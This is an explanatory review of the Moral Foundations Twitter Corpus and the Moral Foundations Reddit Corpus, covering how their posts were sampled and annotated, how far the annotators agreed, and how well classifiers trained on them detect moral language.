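# The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus and the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus

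## What are the two corpora, and which posts do they contain?

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus and the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus are two collections of social media posts. Trained annotators labelled each post for the moral concerns it expresses, such as care for others or respect for authority. The Twitter corpus, published in 2020, has about 35,000 tweets, and the Reddit corpus, published in 2022, has at least 16,000 comments. Researchers use both mainly to train and test programs that look for moral language in collections of text too large for people to read.

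Both corpora come from the laboratory of Morteza Dehghani, a psychologist and computer scientist at the University of Southern California who studies how people express moral values in language. His group had already used labelled tweets about Hurricane Sandy to study charitable giving and labelled tweets from the 2015 Baltimore protests to predict violence. Both sets went into the Twitter corpus. Dehghani also helped write one of the standard lists of moral words and devise the scoring method later used to select posts for the two corpora.

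### Why word lists were not enough

Before these corpora, researchers usually measured moral language by counting words. They took a dictionary that assigns words to moral concerns ("deceive" might count towards loyalty) and tallied the matches in each text. This method takes little effort and is easy to inspect, but it misses moral language that contains no words in the dictionary. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of loyalty to a sports team, which a fan can express without using any term that a list of loyalty words would include.

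*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) documents other faults in the three most common word lists. The first two lists share only 281 words, under half of the older list and about a seventh of the newer. Almost nine in ten words on the third list appear on neither of the others. One list has "deify" but not "deified". A 140-word post counted as being about authority because it contained the word "refuse" once.

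The alternative is a classifier, a program that learns to label texts from examples people have already labelled. It needs thousands of these examples, and they were scarce. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* that moral language is rare in ordinary posts, so most of what an annotator reads is of no use, and that annotators need considerable training to recognise it. The corpora were meant to save other researchers from repeating this work.

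### What the labels mean

The labels come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 and that Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. It sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, called foundations, each with a virtue (what people ought to do) and a vice (what they ought not to do). Much of the research on the theory concerns politics. In the United States, liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives tend to weigh all five of the original foundations more evenly.

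| What the concern is about | Labels in the Twitter corpus | Labels in the Reddit corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Helping others and not hurting them | care, harm | care |
| Fair treatment, not exploiting others | fairness, cheating | equality, proportionality |
| Standing by one's group | loyalty, betrayal | loyalty |
| Respect for authority and tradition | authority, subversion | authority |
| Keeping body and sacred things from contamination | purity, degradation | purity |
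| A moral judgment with no particular foundation | (no label) | thin morality |
| No moral concern | non-moral | non-moral |

The Twitter annotators labelled virtues and vices separately. Hoover and colleagues argue that the two often occur apart, since a tweet that condemns an injury need not call for kindness. The Reddit scheme instead has one label per foundation, except for fairness, which it splits into equality (the concern that everyone should end up with the same) and proportionality (the concern that people should get what they have earned). The split follows a revision of the theory that Dehghani wrote with Mohammad Atari, Haidt and others. It matters especially for politics, because a demand for equal pay and a complaint about people who live off others' work would both count as fairness in the Twitter scheme, although they often come from opposite political sides.

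The Reddit scheme's other new label is thin morality, which marks a moral judgment without assigning it to a foundation. For example, "He is a good man" is plainly a moral judgment, but it doesn't specify whether the man is kind, loyal or devout. The Twitter scheme has no label for such a sentence, so annotators had to guess at a foundation or call it non-moral.

The labels in both corpora describe moral sentiment, meaning the concern that a text expresses, whatever its author believes. For example, a politician's appeal to fairness counts as one even if it is insincere.

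The best-known rival to the theory's list of foundations is morality-as-cooperation, which derives moral values from the problems that people solve by cooperating. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, list its seven domains as family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights. Some of these match foundations closely (deference and authority, for example), but family duty, heroism and property have no foundation of their own. Defenders of the theory reply that the list was never closed and can take in new foundations when the evidence supports them, a point that Trager and colleagues repeat. Researchers have already proposed a foundation for liberty and oppression. Fu and Rizoiu regard the two theories as largely complementary. They may be, but an open list is of limited help to users of the corpora, because the labels are fixed. For example,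 a comment praising a brave rescuer can only be labelled as care or thin morality, or be given no moral label.

### Where the posts came from

Hoover and colleagues chose seven topics for the Twitter corpus that were likely to provoke moral language and popular enough to supply thousands of tweets. They also wanted the topics to vary politically, so they included a movement of the left (Black Lives Matter), one of the right (All Lives Matter), an election that engaged both sides, and a hurricane, which had no political side. The last column of the table gives the share of tweets that at least half of the annotators labeled non-moral.

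| Topic | How the researchers found the tweets | Tweets | Non-moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | Hashtags #AllLivesMatter and #BlueLivesMatter | 4,424 | 39% |
| Black Lives Matter | Hashtags #BLM and #BlackLivesMatter | 5,257 | 30% |
| Baltimore protests | All tweets from cities with protests over the death of Freddie Gray | 5,593 | 69% |
| 2016 US presidential election | Followers of Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and three newspapers | 5,358 | 47% |
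| Hurricane Sandy | Hashtags #HurricaneSandy and #Sandy | 4,591 | 19% |
| #MeToo | Tweets that mention accounts linked to high-profile allegations of sexual misconduct | 4,891 | 33% |
| Hate speech | Tweets with words from a hate speech list, collected by Thomas Davidson and colleagues in 2017 | 4,873 | about 90% |

The topics group tweets by different criteria. People who use a hashtag mean to write about its subject, whereas the Baltimore tweets share only a place and a time, and many are probably about something else. This may be why so few of them carry a moral label. The hate speech tweets share only vocabulary, and the annotators found almost no moral condemnation in them, though one might expect abuse to contain a lot of it.

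For the Reddit corpus, Trager and colleagues took comments from subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, and arranged them in three groups:

- US politics: r/politics, r/Conservative and r/antiwork.
- French politics: r/europe, r/worldnews, r/neoliberal and, again, r/Conservative.
- Everyday moral life: r/AmItheAsshole (where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong), r/confession, r/relationship_advice, r/nostalgia and r/IDontWorkHereLady.

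The paper's figure of 12 subreddits counts r/Conservative twice, so there are 11. The comments on French politics are in English and come from international or American forums, so they are poor evidence of how the French argue among themselves. The everyday group fills the larger gap in the Twitter corpus, which has hardly anything about friends, families and work. Nguyen and colleagues count about 42 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the average Reddit comment and 19 in the average tweet. They date the tweets to 2010–2017 and the comments to 2020–2021.

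### How the researchers picked posts to label

Even on heated topics, most posts express no moral concern, so a purely random sample would have given the annotators thousands of posts with no moral content and few examples of the rarer labels. Both teams therefore used a program to score posts for moral content, then chose many of the posts to be labelled from those with the highest scores.

The scoring method, distributed dictionary representation, relies on word embeddings. An embedding turns each word into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that words which occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers choose a few seed words for a concern; for care these might be words like "compassion" and "protect". The average of the seed words' vectors, *f*, stands for the concern, and the average of the vectors of all the words in a post, *d*, stands for the post. The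 post's score, or loading, is the cosine of the angle between the two:

loading = (*d* · *f*) / (|*d*| |*f*|)

It is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike a word count, it can be high for a post that contains none of the seed words, as long as the post's words appear in similar contexts to the seed words.

For each of the seven Twitter topics, Hoover and colleagues then went through these steps:

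1. They gave every tweet ten loadings, one for each virtue and vice.
2. For each virtue and vice, they took the 500 tweets with the highest loadings.
3. They added 500 tweets with loadings near zero (within one standard deviation of it).
4. They removed duplicates, since a tweet can rank high on several lists at once.

Steps 2 and 3 yield at most 5,500 tweets per topic. The Baltimore set has 5,593, so the published procedure cannot be exact for that topic. For Reddit, Trager and colleagues drew half of each group from comments that scored above the 95th percentile.

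This was a sensible use of the annotators' time, but the share of posts with a given label does not estimate how common that kind of moral language is. On Reddit, the top 5% of comments in the pool make up at least 50% of the sample, so they are overrepresented by a factor of at least ten. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40% of these comments express a moral concern, compared with 4% of the rest. The true rate in the pool would be just under 6%, but in a sample drawn half from each group, the rate would be 22%.

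Comparisons between labels are also unreliable. Each virtue and vice on Twitter had the same quota of 500, however rare it was, which brings the frequencies of rare labels closer to those of common ones. Comparisons between the platforms are no more reliable. Nguyen and colleagues, who count a label if even one annotator gave it, find loyalty in 31% of the tweets and 11% of the Reddit comments. The topics, quotas and annotators all differ, and any of these could produce the gap, so it doesn't show that Twitter users care more about loyalty. Users of the Reddit corpus can't easily correct for the sampling afterwards, because the released data doesn't include the scores.

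The scoring also has a subtler bias towards posts whose words resemble moral vocabulary, even though the corpora were supposed to help programs go beyond that vocabulary. A post that made its moral point in wholly neutral words was unlikely to rank high. Some of these posts got in among the tweets with loadings near zero, but those tweets make up only about a tenth of each topic. Averaging also discards word order, and with it most irony and much of the effect of a "not".

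### How many posts there are, and how to get them

The published totals for the Twitter corpus disagree. Hoover and colleagues report 35,108 tweets, but the seven topics in their table add up to 34,987, which is 121 fewer. Their table of label frequencies includes 88 more hate speech tweets, for a total of 35,075, which is still 33 short. Nguyen and colleagues found 34,987 unique tweets in the released data, and Fu and Rizoiu report the same number, so that is the figure to use for the corpus as researchers have it.

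The size of the Reddit corpus is harder to establish. Trager and colleagues report 16,123 comments, but their table of how many annotators read each comment adds up to 17,821. Nguyen and colleagues count 17,886, as do Fu and Rizoiu. That is over 1,700 more than the reported total, which is too large a difference to be a simple slip, and no explanation has been found. The format of the data may make counting harder, since the fields include the comment's text but no identifying number, and anyone who wants a total has to group the entries by text. But grouping would merge identical comments and lower the count, so it would not explain why the outside counts are higher. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) repeats the headline figures of 35,108 tweets and 16,123 Reddit comments. A study that uses either corpus would do better to report how many posts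 its own copy contains.

The Reddit corpus is easy to obtain from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models. The *Dataset Card for MFRC* lists its fields as the text of each comment, its subreddit and group, the annotator, the labels and the annotator's confidence. The CC BY 4.0 licence allows anyone to reuse and adapt the data with credit.

The Twitter corpus is harder to get. The tweets' text still exists. The release that Nguyen and colleagues describe pairs each tweet with every annotator's labels, and Fu and Rizoiu trained a model on part of the corpus in 2026. Other datasets also include some of the tweets. Wentzel's *MOTIV data* (2023, last updated October 2024), a supplement to a study of moral framing, has a file of the Black Lives Matter tweets with their moral foundations and the county each came from. For the full set, readers can ask Dehghani, the Twitter paper's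 corresponding author.

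## How were the posts annotated, and how far did the annotators agree?

Undergraduate research assistants labeled the posts in both corpora one at a time. Both teams' annotation guides include a sentence that shows how hard this could be: "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible."

### From a post to a set of labels

Hoover and colleagues report that 13 annotators labelled the tweets after repeated training sessions, and that at least three of them read each tweet. In the early stages they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed a label. For the abortion sentence, an annotator would have gone through these steps:

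1. Decide whether the text has moral content, and mark it non-moral if it has none. "Reprehensible" condemns something, so this text has some.
2. Choose the virtue or vice that fits best.
3. Add any others that apply.
4. Note anything odd, such as a foreign language or a repeated text.

The second step is the hard one, because the sentence itself doesn't settle which label is right. A secular liberal who wrote it would probably be angry about restrictions on women's rights, which points to cheating (the vice of fairness), while a conservative Christian would probably be condemning abortion itself, which points to degradation.

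Hoover and colleagues told annotators to rely on explicit signals and to infer what an author meant only when they could strongly defend the inference. They didn't want purely literal readings either. For example, someone who threatens to "MURDER" a dog for being too cute is not expressing harm. Even with these rules, careful annotators could label the abortion sentence as cheating, degradation, or both. The team had also tried asking which concern was the main one in a text. Annotators agreed far less about that than about which concerns were present, so the guide recommends marking only presence.

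For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager and colleagues trained 27 annotators for two months with lectures, readings, discussions and practice. They then kept five, based on their commitment and how well they agreed with the others. These annotators looked first for the foundations, then for thin morality, and marked a comment non-moral if they found neither. They also recorded whether the moral concern was explicit or implicit, and rated their confidence as very, somewhat or not confident.

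This scheme handles the abortion sentence better. An annotator can label it thin morality, which rules out any foundation, or guess at equality or purity and mark the guess "not confident". But Reddit annotators read each comment without the post it answered, because Trager and colleagues left the posts out, mainly for length. On r/AmItheAsshole, annotators therefore labelled verdicts on quarrels they had not read about.

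The number of annotators is uncertain for both corpora. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) and *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) count 23 in the Twitter data. Either ten more people labelled tweets or some people appear under several identifiers. *Beyond Human Judgment* counts six in the Reddit data, and the Reddit paper's appendix also has results for six.

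### How several answers become one label

Both teams combined the annotators' answers by majority vote, giving a post a label if at least half of its annotators chose it, so a tie was enough. This matters most for the election tweets, because nearly nine in ten of them had four annotators. Among the moral labels given to election tweets with an even number of annotators, 60.7% came from ties. These ties account for about 1,800 of the roughly 3,400 moral labels in the whole election set, so requiring more than half of the votes would remove over half of the labels. A tweet can also be labeled both moral and non-moral, if two annotators choose harm and the other two choose non-moral.

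The rule also makes a label easier to get in some topics than in others, because the number of annotators varies. Suppose one annotator in five would see fairness in a certain tweet. With three annotators, as for nearly all the All Lives Matter tweets, the tweet has a 10% chance of getting the label. With four, as for most election tweets, the chance is 18%, and with five, as for most Black Lives Matter tweets, it is 6%. This alone may explain some of the difference between topics in how often a label occurs.

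Other researchers have used other rules. Nguyen and colleagues counted a label if even one annotator gave it. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, kept only the label with the most votes and broke ties at random. Two studies of the same corpus may therefore use quite different labels.

### Two measures of agreement

Both teams report two measures of agreement. The first, Fleiss's kappa, compares the agreement observed with the agreement that chance would produce:

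κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer about the same post, averaged over all posts. *P*ₑ is the share expected to agree if everyone answered at random, saying yes at the group's overall rate. If that rate is *p*, then *P*ₑ = *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is what chance would produce, and negative when it is lower than that.

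The second measure, prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), sets chance agreement at one half, whatever the label's frequency. The formula then reduces to:

PABAK = 2*P* − 1

For a rare label, a PABAK of about 0.9 can mean a fair amount of agreement beyond chance or none. If two annotators ignored the text and each tagged a random 3% of posts, they would agree on 0.03² + 0.97² = 94.2% of posts, nearly always because neither tagged the post. Kappa would be 0, as it should be, but PABAK would be 0.88. If they each tagged 30 posts in 1,000 and 15 of these were the same posts, kappa would rise to 0.48, but PABAK only to 0.94.

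The Twitter results include examples of both. The first two columns of figures come from Hoover and colleagues, and the last follows from PABAK.

| Tweets and label | Kappa | PABAK | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter, loyalty | 0.64 | 0.87 | 93.5% |
| Baltimore, authority | −0.01 | 0.85 | 92.5% |
| Hate speech, purity | 0.10 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Hate speech, authority | −0.10 | 0.57 | 78.5% |
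| Baltimore, non-moral | 0.57 | 0.58 | 79% |
| All Lives Matter, non-moral | 0.02 | 0.16 | 58% |

The first two rows have almost the same PABAK, but their labels differ greatly in quality. The figures imply that annotators used loyalty in about 10% of their judgments on the Black Lives Matter tweets. Random tagging at that rate would give about 60 tweets a majority for loyalty, but 523 had one. For authority in the Baltimore tweets, the implied rate is about 4%. Random tagging at that rate would give about 25 tweets a majority for authority, and 17 had one.

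### Is the agreement "reasonably high"?

Hoover and colleagues acknowledge that the kappas are low but conclude that agreement on each virtue and vice is "reasonably high" after adjustment with PABAK. A handful of disagreements can indeed lower kappa sharply when a label is rare. But PABAK overcorrects, because most of the agreement it then counts comes from posts to which no annotator applied the label. Kappa is the better guide for people who use the corpora to find moral posts, because they need to know whether annotators picked out the same ones.

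By that standard, the claim holds for only some labels. Across the ten virtues and vices, kappa runs from 0.27 to 0.64 in the Black Lives Matter tweets and from −0.10 to 0.37 in the hate speech tweets. In the All Lives Matter tweets, annotators barely agreed beyond chance even on whether a tweet was moral. PABAK for that judgment is also low, because neither answer was rare.

Ren and colleagues mapped which annotators had labelled the same tweets and found separate clusters of annotators, some with no tweets in common. The higher agreement on some topics, such as Black Lives Matter, could therefore reflect the topic or the people who happened to label it.

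The "All" column in the published table matches the Hurricane Sandy column in every row, so it isn't reliable as a summary of the whole corpus. The Sandy figures also look doubtful. They imply that at least 190 tweets were labeled subversion by majority vote, but the paper's table of label counts shows none.

For Reddit, Trager and colleagues describe the adjusted agreement as medium to high, but they show it only in heatmaps without numbers. Skorski and Landowska computed PABAK from the data, merging equality and proportionality into fairness. The table shows their values and the number of comments given each label by majority vote.

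| Foundation | PABAK on Reddit | Comments with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.83 | 323 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 598 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 1,047 |
| Care | 0.67 | 2,032 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | up to 2,308 |

Rarer foundations have higher scores, but PABAK would tend to produce this pattern even if annotators were equally good at all five. The score for whether a comment has any moral content is 0.38, which means about 69% of pairs agreed. These values are rough. Skorski and Landowska give no formula, and their Twitter value for purity (0.58) is lower than random tagging would produce at the rate Ren and colleagues report for purity.

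### Ambiguity or error?

Neither team tried to maximize agreement. Hoover and colleagues argue that moral labels can't be checked against an objective standard, and that consensus is the nearest substitute. If trained people disagree about whether a text expresses purity, the link between the text and purity may be weak, or may exist only for some readers. Training the annotators until they all answer alike would hide that weakness or variation. Any agreed label for the abortion sentence would have to be arbitrary, which supports the argument.

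Trager and colleagues repeat this argument, but they also chose their final annotators partly for agreement. Five people chosen this way will probably agree more than five other trained people would, so the Reddit scores may make the scheme look more reliable than it is.

The opposing view is that much of the disagreement is error. Annotators get tired, misread and forget definitions, and a record of their disagreements preserves the mistakes along with the real differences. Mokhberian and colleagues tried to find the bad labels in both corpora and in a third set of news articles. Their first measure, entropy, scores how widely a post's labels are spread:

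entropy = −Σ *P*(*l*) log *P*(*l*)

*P*(*l*) is label *l*'s share of all the labels the post received. One tweet about Freddie Gray's spinal injury got two votes each for harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral, and one each for authority and subversion. Its entropy is about 1.75 with natural logarithms, compared with 0 for a post with only one label. But entropy is also higher when a post expresses several concerns, even if the annotators agree. For example, it is 0.69 if four annotators all choose both harm and cheating.

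Their second measure, the silhouette coefficient, applies to the label a single annotator gave a post. A language model turns the posts into vectors, and *a* is the post's average distance from other posts with that label. They also compute its average distance from the posts with each other label, and *b* is the smallest of these averages. The coefficient is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, so it is low when the post is more similar to posts with some other label.

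Mokhberian and colleagues removed growing shares of the worst-scoring data, trained a classifier on the rest, and compared it with one trained after random removals. Removing high-entropy posts helped on Twitter, only slightly on Reddit, and not on the news articles. Removing low-silhouette labels helped on all three. These results are only limited evidence of labeling errors, because the data was filtered before the test posts were set aside. This also removed hard cases from the test, so scores could rise even if the classifier was no better.

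Another approach keeps all the labels and models the people who gave them. As Ren argued in the talk *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts* (2025), annotators' reliability and bias vary with the person and the topic, whereas majority vote relies on the assumption that annotators are equally reliable and independent. Ren proposed adding layers for annotators and topics to a language model. One version would estimate each annotator's biases, and another would estimate how often each annotator gives one label when the true label, which is not observed, is a different one.

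By 2026, Ren and colleagues were treating disagreement as a difference in perspective rather than assuming a true answer. They trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a tweet. The average F1 score across foundations was 62.6 out of 100 when the model did not distinguish between annotators and 72.8 when it learned separate weights for each one. Purity and authority improved the most. They conclude that disagreement is more than noise, because a model can learn it.

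Some of the disagreement is clearly systematic, but a systematic pattern need not reflect a moral perspective. Someone who misunderstands purity in the same way every time is as predictable as someone with unusual views about it. Ren and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the model, with only a bias for each person and label. It did about as well when they replaced the learned biases with a count of how often each person used each label. Annotators also worked on different topics, so the identity of a tweet's annotator may help the model identify its subject. The best evidence for real differences comes from annotators who saw similar tweets. Two of them leaned the same way on care but in opposite directions on fairness, which a general habit of giving many or few labels would not explain.

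Skorski and Landowska kept the assumption that each post has true labels, which cannot be observed directly. Their statistical model estimates these labels together with each annotator's error rates. They estimate that the average annotator misses between 41% and 59% of the posts that express a given foundation, and wrongly adds the label to between 4% and 13% of the rest. Some of these misses may be due to annotators following instructions, since Hoover and colleagues asked for "some degree of conservatism" in adding labels to avoid inflating their frequency. The model cannot distinguish an annotator who overlooks a concern from one who applies a stricter standard.

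### Who the annotators were

Hoover and colleagues report the political views of 13 Twitter annotators. Ten were liberal to some degree, one was moderate and two leaned conservative. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 3.55 for fairness, but 1.96 for authority, 1.86 for loyalty and 1.46 for purity. The Reddit annotators also leaned liberal and came from families richer than the American average.

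This could matter a lot because readers who rarely think in terms of purity may miss it in other people's writing, or see it mainly in views they dislike. Ren and colleagues found less agreement on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness, but that doesn't show that politics was the cause.

Both teams collected information about their annotators so that others could study how annotators' traits affect their labels, but there appears to be no published test of this for either corpus. Ren and colleagues could not get the information about the Twitter annotators. Golazizian and colleagues (2024), who include Dehghani, worked on the related problem of predicting a new annotator's labels from a few examples, but Ren and colleagues describe the aim of that work as including new perspectives at lower cost. *MFTCXplain* (2025), which presents a later multilingual corpus of hate speech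 with moral labels, also includes surveys of its annotators but leaves the question to future work.

Evidence from other labelling tasks is mixed. Mokhberian and colleagues cite several studies in which annotators' backgrounds affected their judgments, while Ren and colleagues cite work by Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) in which models gained more from learning annotators' individual habits than from learning shared demographic patterns. The Twitter corpus had only two conservative annotators, too few to separate the effect of their politics from their personal habits. A proper test would need many more annotators from both political sides, labelling the same posts.

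### Tweets that changed labels

The guide for the Reddit corpus includes some relabeled tweets from the earlier corpus to illustrate the split of fairness into equality and proportionality.

| Tweet, in summary | Twitter label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Police officers must treat everyone equally | fairness | equality |
| "All Lives Matter" is a way to dismiss oppression | harm, cheating | equality |
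| A company's charges are fraud | cheating | proportionality |
| Injustice should upset you, not talk about it | cheating | proportionality |
| CNN reports crowds chanting "No justice, no peace" | non-moral | proportionality |

The last change is the most striking because it turns a non-moral tweet into a moral one. Mokhberian and colleagues also picked out this slogan as mislabelled, in a tweet labelled non-moral and degradation. But the revised theory may not fully explain the change. The CNN tweet is a retweet of a news report, and a reader could reasonably say that it describes a moral demand without making one. The Reddit guide's rule that annotators should treat a retweet as endorsing the original message makes a moral label more likely under either version of the theory.

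The choice of proportionality is also debatable. The protesters wanted the police to answer for Freddie Gray's death, which fits the idea that people should get what they deserve. But they were also protesting about how the police treat Black people, which fits equality. The new label of proportionality is even more debatable for the tweet about injustice, because the tweet has a Black Lives Matter hashtag and the guide lists "injustice" among the typical words for equality.

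## How well do classifiers trained on the corpora detect moral values?

A classifier trained on one of the corpora usually does fairly well on other posts from the same corpus and much worse on posts from elsewhere. The published baselines for both corpora use the annotators' majority vote as the correct label, so a classifier gets no credit for a label that only a minority of annotators chose, and disagreement among the annotators limits its score.

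### How the scores work

Suppose four tweets out of ten carry the label "care" by majority vote, and a classifier gives every tweet a score for care between 0 and 1. The four care tweets score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. One of the other six scores 0.6, and the rest score 0.2 or less. If the classifier applies the label to every tweet that scores above 0.5, it labels three tweets, two of them correctly.

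- Precision is the share of the labelled tweets that are right: 2/3, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of the care tweets that the classifier found: 2/4, or 0.50.
- F1 combines the two, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.57.
- AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen care tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen other tweet. There are 24 such pairs, and 22 are in the right order, so it is 0.92.

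Lowering the cutoff to 0.25 would raise F1 to 0.89 and leave the AUC unchanged. F1 also depends on how common the label is. If there were sixty tweets without the label instead of six, with the same spread of scores, the AUC would still be 0.92. But at the original cutoff the classifier would wrongly apply the label to ten of them, and F1 would fall to 0.25.

A low F1 for a rare label partly reflects how F1 is calculated. A useful baseline is a program that gives the label to every post, which has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of posts that carry the label. This baseline is 0.67 for a label on half of the posts and about 0.10 for a label on one post in twenty.

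### The Twitter baselines of 2020

Hoover and colleagues tested four methods that were common at the time. Two counted words from a moral word list, and a third used the embedding scores that had helped to select the tweets. For each of these three, a support vector machine, a standard classifier, learned to predict labels from the resulting numbers. The fourth was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes words in order. The table gives F1 scores for the whole corpus, with virtues and vices merged. The label shares and the yardstick are approximate and based on the paper's label counts.

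| Label | Share of tweets | Labelling every tweet | Older word list | Embeddings | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any moral concern | 53% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Fairness | 18% | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Care | 16% | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Loyalty | 12% | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Authority | 9% | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Purity | 9% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

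The word list did worse at separating moral from non-moral tweets than a program that called every tweet moral. The LSTM did clearly better, though its score of 0.80 was only 0.11 above that baseline. Its score for purity was lower, at 0.41, but was 0.25 above the corresponding baseline.

Hoover and colleagues suggest that the sparsity of individual moral labels may explain the poor scores, because performance improved and varied less when they merged all the moral labels into one. A classifier learns less from a few hundred examples than from several thousand. But merging labels also raises F1 automatically, so the improvement doesn't show how much more the models learned.

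The classifiers did worst on the hate speech tweets. The LSTM's F1 score for detecting moral content was 0.14, below the 0.19 it would have scored by labelling every tweet as moral. The published precision and recall for these tweets also appear to be swapped. For purity, the model using the older word list has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.02. Only about 112 of these tweets carry a purity label, so a recall of 0.02 would mean finding about two of them across ten rounds of testing. Most rounds would then have found none, which is hard to reconcile with an average precision of 0.96. If the columns are swapped, the model found nearly all the purity tweets, but most of the tweets it labelled as purity were false positives. The swap would not affect the F1 scores.

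Annotators often disagree about the same labels that are rare. The LSTM scored 0.83 for authority in the Black Lives Matter tweets and 0.19 in the Baltimore tweets, where the label was about half as common and annotators agreed on it barely more than expected by chance.

### BERT on Reddit

The revised version of *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* includes baseline results from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns general patterns of language from a large body of text, and researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. Trager and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for each label. They weighted errors in inverse proportion to the label's frequency, so errors on rare labels counted more in training.

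The F1 scores were 0.62 for care, 0.58 for equality, 0.51 for purity, 0.45 for loyalty, 0.40 for authority, 0.39 for thin morality and 0.37 for proportionality. Rarity can't explain this order, since purity was the rarest label, with 323 comments, and still scored higher than thin morality, which had 2,414. One possible reason is that purity has a more distinctive vocabulary (disgust, filth, sin), while a judgment about what somebody deserves can use almost any words.

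Classifier performance also depends on the subject of the discussion. Trager and colleagues trained and tested BERT on each group of subreddits separately. It scored 0.51 on authority in US politics and 0.20 in French politics, although about 7% of the comments had that label in both groups. On care, it scored 0.72 in everyday life and 0.43 in French politics.

### From one platform to the other

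Trager and colleagues also trained BERT on each corpus and tested it on the other. To make the comparison fairer, they cut the Twitter data down to the same number of examples per label as the Reddit data.

| Foundation | Tweets, Twitter-trained | Tweets, Reddit-trained | Reddit, Reddit-trained | Reddit, Twitter-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
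| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Fairness | 0.82 | 0.35 | (split in two) | 0.34 |

The fairness row is the least reliable because the Twitter corpus has one fairness label, while the Reddit corpus has separate labels for equality and proportionality. To test Reddit-trained models on tweets, Trager and colleagues counted a prediction of either equality or proportionality as fairness. This is sensible, but the models still found only 23% of the fairness tweets. To test Twitter-trained models on Reddit comments, they used a single prediction of fairness for both Reddit labels. A model that correctly detects fairness in a comment about equal rights is then wrong about proportionality. If no comment carried both labels and the two results were pooled, even a perfect fairness detector would score only 0.67.

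Trager and colleagues call these results "encouraging", and they are evidence that the two corpora have something in common. Only about 2% of the Reddit comments carry a purity label, so labelling every comment as purity would score about 0.04, and the Twitter-trained model scored 0.34. The results are much less encouraging for anyone who wants to use such a model on a new platform. The Twitter-trained model missed 65% of the care comments on Reddit, and 47% of its care labels were wrong. Hoover and colleagues had already advised researchers studying a new subject to label some of their own posts and add them to the corpus for training.

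*Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) reports a far worse failure by a BERT model trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit. The model labelled nearly everything non-moral, and its F1 was 0.04 for authority, 0.07 for loyalty, 0.09 for care and 0.12 for fairness. Its micro-F1 was still 0.62, not far below the 0.69 of a BERT trained on Reddit, because micro-F1 pools the decisions on all labels and the common non-moral label dominates.

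The way Naranbat and colleagues prepared the data probably explains much of the gap between their scores and those of Trager and colleagues. They kept only the labels whose names occur in both corpora, which removed the Twitter labels for vices such as harm. A model trained on the remaining Twitter data has no examples of harm to learn from, yet the Reddit label for care covers harm too. Naranbat and colleagues also gave rare labels no extra weight.

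They conclude that transfer from Twitter to Reddit lowers micro-F1 far more than transfer the other way, but they compare scores on different test sets. Compared with a model trained on the platform being tested, a Twitter-trained model loses about 0.06 on Reddit, while a Reddit-trained model loses about 0.10 on Twitter, so transfer from Reddit to Twitter has the larger drop. The scores for individual moral labels still support their conclusion, because a Reddit-trained BERT reached 0.31 to 0.46 on tweets.

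### Training on several sources at once

An obvious remedy is to train on more varied text. In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) combined 20,628 tweets from six of the seven Twitter topics, 13,995 Reddit comments and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination. The Reddit corpus doesn't label virtues and vices separately, so they inferred those labels with a program that scores how positive or negative a text sounds. This is a rough substitute, because people can sound angry when they demand kindness or cheerful when they celebrate cruelty.

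One version of MoralBERT uses domain-adversarial training. A second part of the network predicts which platform a text came from, and training adjusts the shared part to make that prediction fail. This is meant to remove each platform's style while keeping the signals of morality that the platforms share. Average F1 rose only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.48, on held-out posts from the three platforms used in training. When Preniqi and colleagues trained only on Twitter and Reddit and tested on Facebook, it rose from 0.22 to 0.24, about the same as GPT-4 scored without any training examples.

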